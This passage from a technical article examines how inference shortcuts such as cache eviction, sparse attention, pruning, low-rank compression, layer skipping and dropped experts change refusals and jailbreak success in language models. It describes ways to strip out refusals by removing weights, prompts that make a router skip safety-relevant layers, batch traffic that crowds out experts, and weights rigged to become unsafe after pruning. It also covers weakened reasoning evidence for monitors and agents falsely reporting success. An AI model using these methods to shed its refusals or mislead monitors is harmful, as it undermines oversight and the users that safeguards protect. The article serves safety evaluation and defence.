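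The second increase is large and barely overlaps with the variation between seeds, but Ni and Lao scored replies by matching refusal phrases. If the harmful words are missing, the model may answer a harmless version of the question, which would count as a successful attack. The results are therefore good evidence that FastKV made the model refuse less often, but weaker evidence that attackers got useful help.

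Their repair, AnchorKV, changes the score that decides which tokens to keep. They take the average key vector of harmful prompts at layer 15 and subtract the average for harmless paraphrases. The resulting direction is the "harm anchor". Each token gets a harm score $h_t$, which measures how far its key lies along this direction beyond a threshold (and is zero below it). The new retention score is

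$$s_t=a_t-\lambda\,\bar a\,h_t$$

where $a_t$ is FastKV's own score, $\bar a$ its average and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The first four tokens and the 30% with the highest original scores are exempt from the penalty. Ni and Lao then measured jailbreak success and the average score on LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Jailbreak success | LongBench score |
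|---|---|---|
| 0 (FastKV) | 0.68 | 47.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 47.55 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 47.48 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 46.57 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 44.81 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 43.68 |

The LongBench score with the full cache was 49.23. Penalties from 1 to 30 kept the jailbreak success rate between 0.13 and 0.17. Above 30, the success rate rose again and eventually exceeded the rate with no penalty. Ni and Lao attribute this reversal to the loss of ordinary content, since a very strong penalty overrides the importance of every token that isn't exempt.

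The sweep used only one seed. Ni and Lao blame the original problem on deleting too many harmful-looking tokens, so it is hard to explain why AnchorKV, which deletes more of them, would fix it. Perhaps partial deletion disguises the request while fuller deletion makes it unanswerable, but counting refusal phrases can't confirm or rule this out. LongBench also wouldn't show whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

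### When eviction blunts an attack

Deleting the harmful words can also defend against jailbreaks. Ni and Lao describe an earlier method, RobustKV, that relies on the same pattern. A jailbreak's wrapper has to attract attention to get past the safeguards, so the request inside it tends to rank low. RobustKV typically deletes the lowest-ranked 20% of tokens in every head to remove that request. The RobustKV paper also found that SnapKV, at typical settings, hardly changed the success of jailbreaks.

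Much tighter budgets do reduce harmful output. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) limited SnapKV and a similar method, PyramidKV, to 64 prompt tokens. They used two sets of 50 jailbreaks designed for reasoning models, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the replies on a six-point scale. On one set, SnapKV lowered the average rating of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 2.92 to 0.78. The model's score on AIME competition problems also fell, from 47% to 20%. PyramidKV had a smaller effect on QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, lowering the rating from 3.46 to 3.08 and AIME accuracy from 67% to 60%.

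Under these two methods, the models refused less often and made more failed attempts to answer the harmful request. Yang and colleagues say this pattern is specific to reasoning models, but their control experiment suggests otherwise. With SnapKV, the rate of failed attempts on the same jailbreaks rose from 10.5% to 26.4% for a non-reasoning Llama model and from 8.2% to 21.0% for a non-reasoning Qwen model.

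A lab shouldn't count this incompetence as a safeguard, because it would shrink or disappear if the operator raised the budget or an attacker found a jailbreak short enough to fit within it. In published results, eviction makes jailbreaks more successful, less successful or about equally successful, depending on the policy, the budget and how the evaluator judges the replies.

Eviction may also weaken safety methods that read a model's written reasoning. Ai, He and Guo (2026), in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, kept the text of the reasoning fixed and compressed the cache that held it. Under ten eviction methods, the models could still reach competitive accuracy, but the visible reasoning supported their answers much less well. A method that quantized the cache instead of deleting entries did much less damage. If a monitor reads the full reasoning while the model can use only part of it,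 the text is weaker evidence of what produced the answer.

There is little evidence on how eviction affects safety because most developers of these methods measure other things. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* notes that none of the cache compression papers it lists tests whether safety alignment survives compression. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026), a survey of cache optimization, similarly says that trustworthiness is rarely measured. It warns that methods tuned to typical text may delete rare but critical information and cause an agent to report success when it has failed.

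### Skipping entries without deleting them

In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. The simplest version uses a fixed pattern, such as a *sliding window* of the most recent few thousand tokens. Once the conversation is longer than the window, new tokens can no longer attend directly to a system instruction at the beginning, although the instruction can still affect them through the tokens in between.

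*Top-k selection* instead chooses the $k$ most relevant entries for each new token. DeepSeek's version, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, uses a small "lightning indexer" to score each earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\max(0,\;q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

Comparing the indexer's queries $q$ and keys $k$ takes much less compute than comparing the main model's, and the weights $w$ combine several such comparisons. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, so its compute grows in proportion to the text's length $L$ instead of $L^2$. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, so it becomes the bottleneck for very long texts, as *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) points out.

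The error formula applies here too, with $e$ as the total weight of the skipped entries. Skipping has an advantage over eviction because the program chooses again at every token. In the bank example, a good selector could skip the secrecy instruction for the question about opening hours and still include it when the customer asks for the system prompt.

A poor selector might miss the defensive instruction at that point too. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that the attacker's request made up a larger share of the most attended tokens when a model leaked its prompt than when it didn't. Selecting by attention with a small $k$ could therefore drop the instruction in cases where it already has little influence.

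### Sparse attention added after training

An operator can add top-k selection to an existing model without changing its weights, so the model has never had to work with missing entries. How much this harms its abilities depends on the test. *UNIQUE* (2026) applied an earlier method, Quest, to an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and let it read 512 tokens at a time. The model scored 84.14 on RULER, which largely tests whether a model can find particular facts in a long text, but only 21.72 on LongBench-Pro, which requires broader understanding. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens raised its RULER score to 91.67. A safety instruction can fail because the selector omits it, or because the selector omits the surrounding text that shows when it applies.

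Newer methods lose less performance. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) groups tokens by meaning instead of position. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, the average score over thirteen long-text tasks stayed close to the score with full attention. However, only 8 of this model's 32 layers use full attention even without the method, so the method had fewer layers to disrupt. These tasks test ability, so they don't show whether the method affects refusals.

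*Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) trained an indexer for four Llama 3 models while keeping all their other weights fixed, an approach between an added method and a fully trained one. The indexer learns to predict what the model attends to, but the model isn't trained to compensate for what the indexer misses.

### Sparse attention built into the model

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 to work with sparse attention, starting from its previous model. It first trained the indexer alone on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate full attention. It then trained the whole model with the 2,048-token limit on another 944 billion tokens, and kept the limit during the later training that shapes how the model answers users.

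If a lab runs safety tests on such a model as released, sparse attention is part of the reference configuration, like gpt-oss's native 4-bit weights. Switching to full attention, or lowering the limit to save money, would create a configuration the tests didn't cover. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, combines two approximations. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 of its layers select 512 entries each, and 20 others read a cache that condenses the text 128 to 1.

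DeepSeek compared an experimental version of V3.2 with its predecessor on standard benchmarks, user preferences and long documents, and found no substantial loss. The comparison lists no tests of refusals or jailbreaks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) later found that 0.33% of harmful requests to V3.2 succeeded when made directly, and 9.60% succeeded with jailbreaks. For V3.2-Speciale, which has the same architecture, the rates were 11.67% and 45.33%.

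These figures show that a model with trained sparse attention can refuse reliably, and that the gap between the two models must have a cause other than sparse attention. The cause is probably the final training, since DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning data. Neither figure isolates the effect of sparse attention, which would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model that uses full attention. Safety benchmarks also tend to use short prompts, and DeepSeek's selector skips nothing when there are fewer than 2,048 tokens.

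### Linear approximations

*Linear attention* replaces the exponential of the match score with a product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is some fixed or learned function. In its basic form, leaving out normalization, the output becomes

$$\sum_i \bigl(\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_i)\bigr)\,v_i=\Bigl(\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}\Bigr)\phi(q).$$

The sum on the right doesn't depend on the query, so the model can add each new token to it and discard the token's key and value. Memory use stays constant however long the text gets. But the model has to fit everything into one table of fixed size, where later text can interfere with an earlier instruction. Most current designs are hybrids that keep full attention in some layers.

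Converting a finished model to linear attention requires more training. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) trained its converted models on general educational web text and warns that this may have diminished their alignment and their ability to follow instructions. It says all existing conversion methods of this kind share this shortcoming. Converted models have since improved at reasoning. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) replaced three quarters of the full-attention layers in two models, which then averaged 67.6% and 72.2% on reasoning tests, compared with 21.6% for the best earlier conversion. Neither result measures how often a converted model refuses.

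Safety tests of a converted model should require it to write replies. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) cites a converted 7-billion-parameter model that came within 0.2 points of the original when the evaluator compared the probabilities of given answers, but was 20.8 points behind when both models had to write their answers. A multiple-choice safety test scored by probabilities could miss a similar loss.

Even models that learn linear attention from the start can have weaknesses that common benchmarks don't show. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led the initial training of M2 at the Chinese company MiniMax, describes an earlier hybrid that looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time but had clear deficits in multi-step reasoning at a larger scale. The company also tried adding sliding windows to a partly trained model, and performance fell noticeably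 as texts got longer. Sun attributes this to heads that retrieve distant text, which form early in training and hardly change afterward. MiniMax therefore used full attention for M2 in October 2025, but VentureBeat reports that its next model, M3, has a new sparse attention mechanism.

Hybrids also give attackers a new target. *CLASP* (2026) studies "hidden state poisoning", an attack on models whose layers keep a running memory of the text. Pure transformers don't have this weakness, so jailbreak tests developed for ordinary attention may not include such attacks.

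### Why short test prompts can miss the change

Eviction and top-k selection with a fixed budget have no effect until the text exceeds that budget. Many standard safety prompts are one sentence long. If the prompt and reply together have 800 tokens, a model that selects 2,048 entries computes the same attention as it would without the limit. In an agent's session of 100,000 tokens, the same model attends to about 2% of the tokens at each step. A safety test with short prompts can therefore give identical results with and without the optimization, even if the optimized model ignores its system instructions in long sessions.

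Methods that keep a percentage of the cache entries, as in the experiments with FastKV and the leaked system prompts, can affect much shorter texts. Linear attention changes the calculation from the first few tokens, but a short text uses little of its memory's capacity.

Test prompts must be long enough that the program deletes or skips some entries, and the evaluator should log how many. The system instruction should come first, with realistic material between it and the harmful request. The evaluator should vary the position of the request, because some methods, such as StreamingLLM, always keep the end of the text. The evaluator should also run the same prompts with full attention. In the test with 3,000 to 4,000 words, the defense failed even without compression, so an evaluator who tested only the compressed model on long prompts could blame eviction for a weakness that was already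 there.

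## Pruning, low-rank factors and skipped layers

Pruning, low-rank factorization and layer skipping are approximate methods that leave out part of the network, whereas sparse attention uses the whole network but skips part of the text. Pruning and factorization change the weights once, before deployment. Layer skipping selects the layers to omit while the model runs, so the approximation differs from prompt to prompt.

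### Choosing which weights to remove

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Scattered zeros speed up inference only if the hardware can skip them, so engineers often use a regular pattern, such as two zeros in every group of four weights ("2:4"), or remove whole layers. Common methods differ in how they decide which weights matter least:

- *Magnitude pruning* removes the smallest weights.
- *Wanda* multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input on some calibration text, $|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert$, and removes the weights with the lowest products.
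- *SNIP* multiplies each weight by the gradient of the model's loss, which estimates how much the loss would change without that weight.
- *SparseGPT* tries to reproduce the layer's output with fewer weights, and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for those it removes. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), it can remove 50% to 60% of the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model in under 4.5 hours, with little loss in text prediction.

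The quantization example used four weights, 0.42, −0.10, 0.03 and 0.70, with calibration inputs 1, 2, 10 and 1. If one weight is to be removed, magnitude pruning removes 0.03, the smallest in absolute value. Wanda removes −0.10, because the absolute value of its weight times its input, 0.20, is the lowest. A reconstruction method could also remove −0.10 and then lower the third weight to 0.01 to restore the output. In this example, the second input rises to 40 on harmful requests, and a negative output makes the model refuse.

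| Method | Remaining weights | Calibration output | Output on a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42, −0.10, 0.03, 0.70 | 1.22 | −2.58 |
| Magnitude | 0.42, −0.10, 0, 0.70 | 0.92 | −2.88 |
| Wanda | 0.42, 0, 0.03, 0.70 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Reconstruction | 0.42, 0, 0.01, 0.70 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The reconstruction method matches the original perfectly on the calibration text but loses the refusal. Magnitude pruning keeps the refusal only by chance, because it does not use the inputs.

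### Replacing a matrix with two thin ones

Low-rank factorization replaces a weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones. It starts from the *singular value decomposition*, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each piece takes the input's component along one direction $v_k$, scales it by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and outputs the result along another direction $u_k$. If an engineer keeps only the $r$ pieces with the largest singular values of an $n\times m$ matrix, the two thin factors need $r(n+m)$ numbers instead of $nm$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, keeping 1,024 pieces halves the storage.

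Suppose a matrix has singular values 10, 5 and 0.5. Its squared norm, the sum of their squares, is 125.25. Dropping the third component removes only 0.25 of that, or 0.2%, but the compressed matrix then maps any input along the third direction to zero. This hardly matters if inputs are about equally strong in all three directions. For an input with components 1, 1 and 20, however, the original matrix produces outputs of 10, 5 and 10, while the compressed matrix produces 10, 5 and 0, losing 44% of the output's squared length.

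### When refusal lies in the discarded part

*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025), like the studies of quantization, examines what happens to the single direction in the activations that largely controls refusal. It writes this refusal vector as a combination of a matrix's output directions, $\sum_k \lambda_k u_k$. After compression, the matrix can't produce the components along the discarded directions, so the squared error is the sum of $\lambda_k^2$ over those directions. If the refusal vector in the example is $0.6\,u_1+0.8\,u_3$, the compressed matrix can produce only $0.6\,u_1$, and 64% of the vector's squared length is lost.

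Refusal might plausibly depend on weak pieces, because safety training usually makes small adjustments to a finished model. An adjustment of strength 0.5 in a direction that the matrix didn't use before would become a weak piece like the third one, which compression discards. An adjustment that strengthened an already strong piece would survive. The calculation also covers only one matrix. A model adds up the outputs of many layers, so other layers may still supply the missing component.

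The measurements by Asante and colleagues don't settle this, because their compressed Llama 2 was a base model without chat training, which rarely refused anything. The compressed versions leaked more personal data from earlier in a conversation, unless the prompt contained examples of such leaks, and judged ethical questions less accurately. But they recited fewer email addresses from the training data, at most 0.79% compared with 3.99% for the original. That baseline may be wrong, since the paper elsewhere gives 1.91% for the original and 3.99% for a version fine-tuned on mathematics, but the compressed models' rate is lower either way. They also often lost less accuracy when an attacker changed the wording of a question, though a weaker model has less accuracy to lose.

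### The 2024 brittleness result

Much of the concern about pruning and safety goes back to Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They wanted to know whether anyone could remove a model's refusals without damaging the rest of it. Using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, they scored every weight twice with SNIP, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They then removed weights that scored high for safety but not for usefulness. (They call these single weights "neurons".)

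Removing less than 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights raised the success rate of harmful requests from near zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests, so a model at 50% has lost roughly 40% of its advantage over guessing.

The low-rank version of the experiment more clearly preserved the model's usefulness. Wei and colleagues removed the parts of each matrix that mattered most for refusals, after excluding everything that overlapped with the 96 directions most important for ordinary instructions. Accuracy stayed at 58%, but 71% of plain harmful requests succeeded, and 97% succeeded when the attacker added an adversarial suffix, which is text that a program has optimized to defeat refusals. The change affected fewer than 100 of each matrix's 4,096 directions.

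Without the exclusion step, removing the single most safety-relevant direction from each matrix reduced accuracy to 38%, about the level of guessing. So refusing also relies on strong directions that the model needs for everything else, and ordinary compression would normally keep those.

The experiment shows what an attacker with access to the weights can do, not that ordinary compression has the same effect. An ordinary compression program doesn't search for refusal weights and wouldn't necessarily remove the same ones. In the most effective settings, Wei and colleagues protected only about the top 5% of weights by usefulness. They could remove a weight just below that cut-off, but a program that removes the least useful half would keep it.

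Developers may be able to make refusals less concentrated. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually removed the safety-critical neurons while fine-tuning the model, which forced it to relearn refusals elsewhere. This reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90%.

### What ordinary pruning does to refusals

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed half the weights of two Llama chat models. They ran Wanda with two kinds of calibration text, either general instructions without safety content or harmful requests with refusals. These are the shares of 100 harmful requests that succeeded:

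| Model and pruning method | Plain request | With adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion, original | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, refusal text | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, general text | 17% | 24% |
| Magnitude | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, original | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, refusal text | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, general text | 4% | 13% |

Pruning with Wanda hardly changed the response to plain requests, so a test using only those requests would have missed the damage. When Wanda was calibrated on general text, the suffix attacks became 12 to 15 points more successful, about three standard errors in each model. Calibrating on refusal text seems to have prevented much of this increase, as the four-weight example would suggest, but that text came from the same collection of requests as the test prompts. The scoring matched refusal phrases, so some of the magnitude-pruned model's "successes" may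 be nonsense.

Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to a shift in the refusal direction. Its cosine similarity to the original was between 0.34 and 0.90 after pruning, while quantization left the direction almost unchanged. But they let the best layer and token position vary between models, and a direction from another position could differ even in the unpruned model. Both stayed the same in only one pruned model, the Llama 3 version calibrated on general text. Its similarity was 0.90, yet it lost more safety than the version with a similarity of 0.73. The measure therefore doesn't predict how much safety a pruned model has lost.

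They also tried a repair that adds a small multiple of the original refusal direction back into one layer's weights. In the best case, it reduced attack success from 17% to about 10%, a relative drop of 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, but that doesn't rule out more refusals of harmless requests.

Besides the safety problem, removing half the weights greatly reduces a model's capability. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama pruned with Wanda kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. Its score on school mathematics fell from 76.8% to 19.5%, and to 4.4% with the 2:4 pattern. They also conclude from about 30 datasets that a model that keeps its performance has not necessarily kept its safety.

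Other studies found that pruning can make a model more or less safe. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* describes the effect of pruning on safety as non-linear and dependent on how the developer aligned the model. Yang and colleagues found that pruning made two distilled DeepSeek models less harmful but QwQ-32B more harmful. The pruning objective also affects safety. In *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), models pruned with a version of SparseGPT designed to limit social bias produced fewer unsafe replies than models pruned with the standard method at the same sparsity, in all three model families tested.

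Pruning can also be used to improve safety. Wei and colleagues removed the weights in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that mattered *least* for refusals, which made the model slightly more resistant to attacks that manipulate sampling. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports a larger gain from removing weights that promote unsafe replies, which raised refusals on one set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. But according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removing such weights made aligned models refuse more, while models without alignment training refused less even though their replies became less harmful.

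A pruning score made for compression isn't a good guide to which layers need protection. Liu and colleagues found that the pruning scores SNIP and Wanda highlight different layers from the ones where noise and quantization damage safety most. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that someone can also design a model's weights so that it behaves well until a user prunes it.

### Retraining after pruning

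Removing whole layers damages a model so badly that developers normally retrain it afterward, which they call *healing*. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models lost at least 93% of their scores on mathematics and calling software tools. Their refusal rates on unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%.

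Healing restored many abilities, but its effect on refusals depended on the training data. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. When Dhoka and colleagues healed it with an equal mix of data, including safety examples written by the original, it again refused more than half of the harmless prompts. A planning program meant to maximize recovery within a fixed budget assigned no safety data, and the resulting model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

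The planning program had optimized the average of the rates for the two kinds of correct response, which is 0.73 for the original Qwen and 0.72 for the model healed without safety data. By that score, healing restored 99% of the original's safety, although the model now answered half of the unsafe prompts instead of 3%.

*Distillation* trains the smaller model to imitate the original's outputs. Von Rad and colleagues tested Minitron models, which NVIDIA made by cutting an 8-billion-parameter Llama in half and retraining it this way. The halved models kept 92% to 95% of the original's knowledge score but only 45% to 49% of its score for following instructions, which would concern any operator who relies on system prompts.

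### Skipping layers for some tokens

Some tokens are easier to predict than others, so a model could save time by using fewer layers for them. With *early exit*, the program stops partway through the network once an intermediate prediction looks confident enough. With *layer skipping*, a small network called a router decides at each layer whether a token needs it. If $F_\ell$ is the layer and $A_\ell$ a cheap substitute, the next activation is

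$$h_{\ell+1}=\begin{cases}F_\ell(h_\ell) & \text{if the router runs the layer}\\ A_\ell(h_\ell) & \text{if it skips the layer.}\end{cases}$$

These methods are approximate when the shortened computation determines the output. LayerSkip, an early-exit system, can instead use its early exits to draft tokens that the full network then checks. With strict verification, this is ordinary speculative decoding and therefore exact.

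Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, measured how two layer-skipping systems changed the safety of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

| | Original | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 31.3% |
| Harmful replies, human-written jailbreaks | 9.0% | 55.4% | 45.6% |
| Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest | 4.4% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
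| Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test | 67.0% | 65.5% | 63.4% |

FlexiDepth lost only 1.4 points on the knowledge test and still refused nearly all StrongREJECT requests, but it gave five times as many harmful replies to the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. A lab that checked only general accuracy and refusals of plain requests would have seen almost nothing wrong.

FlexiDepth also adds trained components to the model, so skipping layers might not be the cause of the harmful replies. To test this, Li and Harris forced FlexiDepth to run every layer that it would have skipped. Its rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak fell from 41.7% to 7.6%, about the same as the original model's. Restoring the layers only while the model read the prompt gave 9.6%, and restoring them only while it wrote the reply gave 36.4%. Most of the increase in harmful replies therefore came from skipping layers while the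 model read the prompt. The prompt sets apparently differed, because 41.7% corresponds to 40 of 96 prompts and none of the restored rates is possible with 96, but the drop is probably too large for this difference to explain.

Whether running more layers helps depends on which ones they are. In a smaller test, restoring only layer 18 during prompt processing cut harmful replies from 50% to 22%, but restoring only layer 32 changed nothing. The model often complied with requests that it internally represented as harmful. A simple classifier could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests well using the activations at layer 16, yet skipping one later layer sometimes turned a refusal into compliance.

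Skipping layers increased total computation on the WildJailbreak prompts by 78%. FlexiDepth complied more often than the original model, and complying takes more words than refusing, so its replies were almost three times as long as the original model's.

SafeDepth, Li and Harris's proposed system, trains the router on examples where running or skipping a particular layer made the reply safe. It reduced harmful replies on WildJailbreak to 30.2%, still more than three times the original rate, and brought false refusals on XSTest back to 4.0%. Its MMLU accuracy was 58.8%, well below FlexiDepth's. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) modifies a method that prunes differently for each prompt, so that it keeps the parts of the network that matter for refusal when a prompt looks adversarial. Refusal rates were up to 50% higher than with the unmodified method for the same amount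 of computation.

The router chooses which layers to skip based on the prompt, so an average over ordinary text is poor evidence of how skipping affects the prompts that matter for safety. Suppose skipping causes a KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token on ordinary prompts but 0.5 on disguised harmful ones, which make up one prompt in a thousand. The average is 0.0015 nats, less than half of what Helcig and colleagues measured for their nearly lossless Llama. An attacker could look for wordings that lead the router to skip the layers needed for refusal.

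### Skipping experts, and other users' requests

A mixture-of-experts model takes a weighted sum of the outputs of each token's experts, with weights that usually sum to one. An operator can save computation by using fewer experts per token than the model used in training. If the program rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, the error has the same formula as the error from deleting cache entries, and its size varies from token to token.

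In a mixture-of-experts model, refusals may depend on which experts run. Li and Harris cite a method, RASA, that makes these models safer by repairing particular experts and keeping the routing consistent. An operator who reduces the number of experts could therefore remove one that matters for refusals, even if it contributes little to ordinary text.

Other users' requests can also affect refusals in the designs mentioned earlier that limit how many tokens each expert can take. Suppose a batch has 64 tokens, each token needs one of eight experts, and each expert accepts up to ten tokens. If 14 tokens need the same expert, four of them have to skip the layer or use another expert, depending on the system. Which four are affected may depend only on their order in the batch.

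If that expert is important for recognizing a disguised harmful request, the model might refuse it in one batch and comply in another, even at temperature 0 and without rounding. An attacker could make this more likely by sending extra requests that compete for the same expert. A safety test that runs prompts one at a time may never reach the limit, so the evaluator has to mix the test prompts with realistic traffic and record how many tokens went without their chosen expert.

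## Which safety claims carry over to an optimized model

After changing the served configuration, a lab can repeat all its safety tests or, with much less work, measure the divergence from the original model and argue that the change is too small to matter. A small average divergence isn't enough to support that argument, because the studies of quantization, pruning and skipped layers include models that stayed close to the original on average but refused much less often. The lab can calculate how much a safety rate could have changed for a given average divergence.

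### How far a safety rate can move

Suppose a lab measures a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per token on text that the reference model generated. That is a fortieth of the divergence for Helcig and colleagues' nearly lossless Llama. The divergence adds up over tokens, so the total for a 500-token reply is $D=0.05$.

*Pinsker's inequality* converts this total into a limit on the total variation distance (TV):

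$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{D/2}=0.158$$

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the same inequality for a distance defined as twice this one. An event can be any set of replies, such as all those with working instructions for a weapon. Its probability can therefore move by up to 15.8 percentage points.

A sharper limit comes from sorting all replies into two groups, bad ones and the rest. Merging outcomes like this can't increase a divergence, a property that van Erven and Harremoës call data processing. If the reference model gives a bad reply with probability $a$ and the served model with probability $b$, then

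$$a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}\le D.$$

With $D=0.05$, a failure rate of 1% can rise to about 7.8%, and a one-in-a-million event to about 4.9%.

A simple example produces the second figure. Suppose a served model copies the reference model, except that at every token it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of switching to a harmful reply. Text from the reference model almost never contains that reply, so the lab only sees each ordinary token lose 0.01% of its probability, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token. Over 500 tokens, the served model switches in 4.9% of its replies.

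The limits are tighter if the lab measures the divergence on text that the served model wrote, because the bad replies then appear in the text and add to the average. With a total divergence of 0.05, the 1% rate can rise to at most 5.5%, and the one-in-a-million event to at most 0.64%. At 0.64%, only about one reply in 156 is bad, so a lab that samples 100 replies could easily miss the bad ones and underestimate the divergence.

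These are worst cases, and real optimizations usually change behavior much less. The 4-bit version of Beam diverged by 0.029 nats per token, or 14.5 nats over 500 tokens. That is enough to allow almost any change in behavior, but its refusal rate on harmful requests changed by only 0.4 points. A large divergence therefore doesn't prove harm, and even a small one guarantees little unless it is far smaller than most approximate methods achieve.

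### Limiting the ratio instead of the average

An average can't support a claim about rare events, because a rare event contributes almost nothing to it. To guarantee that the probability of a one-in-a-million event at most doubles, the total divergence over the whole reply would have to stay below about 0.0000003 nats. Rounding alone can exceed that limit, since a logit shift of 0.02 between two equally likely tokens adds 0.00005 nats, about 160 times as much.

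A limit on the likelihood ratio at every token protects the claim. Suppose that after any text, the served model's log probability for each token is within 0.001 of the reference model's. Over a reply of up to 500 tokens, the log probabilities then differ by at most 0.5. No such reply, and therefore no set of them, can be more than $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as likely as under the reference model.

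Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person, uses the same rule. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) explains it in terms of "bad outcomes". Adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of a bad outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, and the values of $\epsilon$ add up over successive steps.

This table shows the highest rate that each kind of limit allows for a 500-token reply:

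| Rate in the reference model | Average divergence of 0.0001, Pinsker | Average divergence of 0.0001, two groups | Log ratio of at most 0.001 at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.8% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| 1% | 16.8% | 7.8% | 1.65% |
| One in a million | 15.8% | 4.9% | 1.65 in a million |

For common events, the average does about as well as the ratio. (The 69.7% is lower than 1.65 times 50% because the other replies must keep at least 61% of their probability.)

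Mironov's own proposal is a compromise between the two. The *Rényi divergence* of order $\alpha$ averages a power of the likelihood ratio, so large ratios count for more as $\alpha$ grows. If the served model's divergence from the reference is at most $\epsilon$ for the whole reply, then

$$b\le\left(e^{\epsilon}a\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to about one in a thousand at order 2, but only to about four in a million at order 10.

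A lab has to derive a limit on the ratio from how the software works, because sampling can miss the text with the worst ratio. If an optimization moves every logit by at most $\delta$, it moves the log probabilities by at most $2\delta$ at temperature 1, so a limit of 0.001 requires logits accurate to 0.0005. Bfloat16 is far too coarse for that, so ordinary rounding already breaks this limit.

A program can enforce the limit directly only if it has access to the reference model's probabilities. Relaxed verification provides them because it already runs the target model, and both lenience and Hibana's rule limit the ratio. However, the factors they allow per token are much larger and can multiply over a reply. With quantization or eviction, computing the original model's probabilities for every token would cancel the savings.

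### Divergence measured on the wrong prompts

Even a tiny divergence between the original and optimized models limits how much their replies can differ only on the prompts where the lab measured it. A divergence measured on encyclopedia articles places no limit on how much replies to a jailbreak can differ. An attacker can also search for prompts where the two models differ most, so a claim about attacks would need a limit that holds for every prompt.

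Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, show that quantization can damage some of a model's knowledge much more than the rest. They reduced the activations of four models to 4 bits and asked factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. Perplexity correctly predicted which of two quantization settings would lose more answers in 33 of 34 pairs. But at the best settings, perplexity rose by only 6–16% while accuracy fell by 10–23%. The models were six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other models knew as one that all of them knew.

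Average loss can also fail to distinguish two builds of the same model. One version of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a loss within 0.05 nats per token of another's, but its accuracy on questions was 11 percentage points lower. These tests don't measure refusals, but a correct response to an unusual jailbreak might be lost as easily as a rarely mentioned fact, since neither contributes much to an average over ordinary text.

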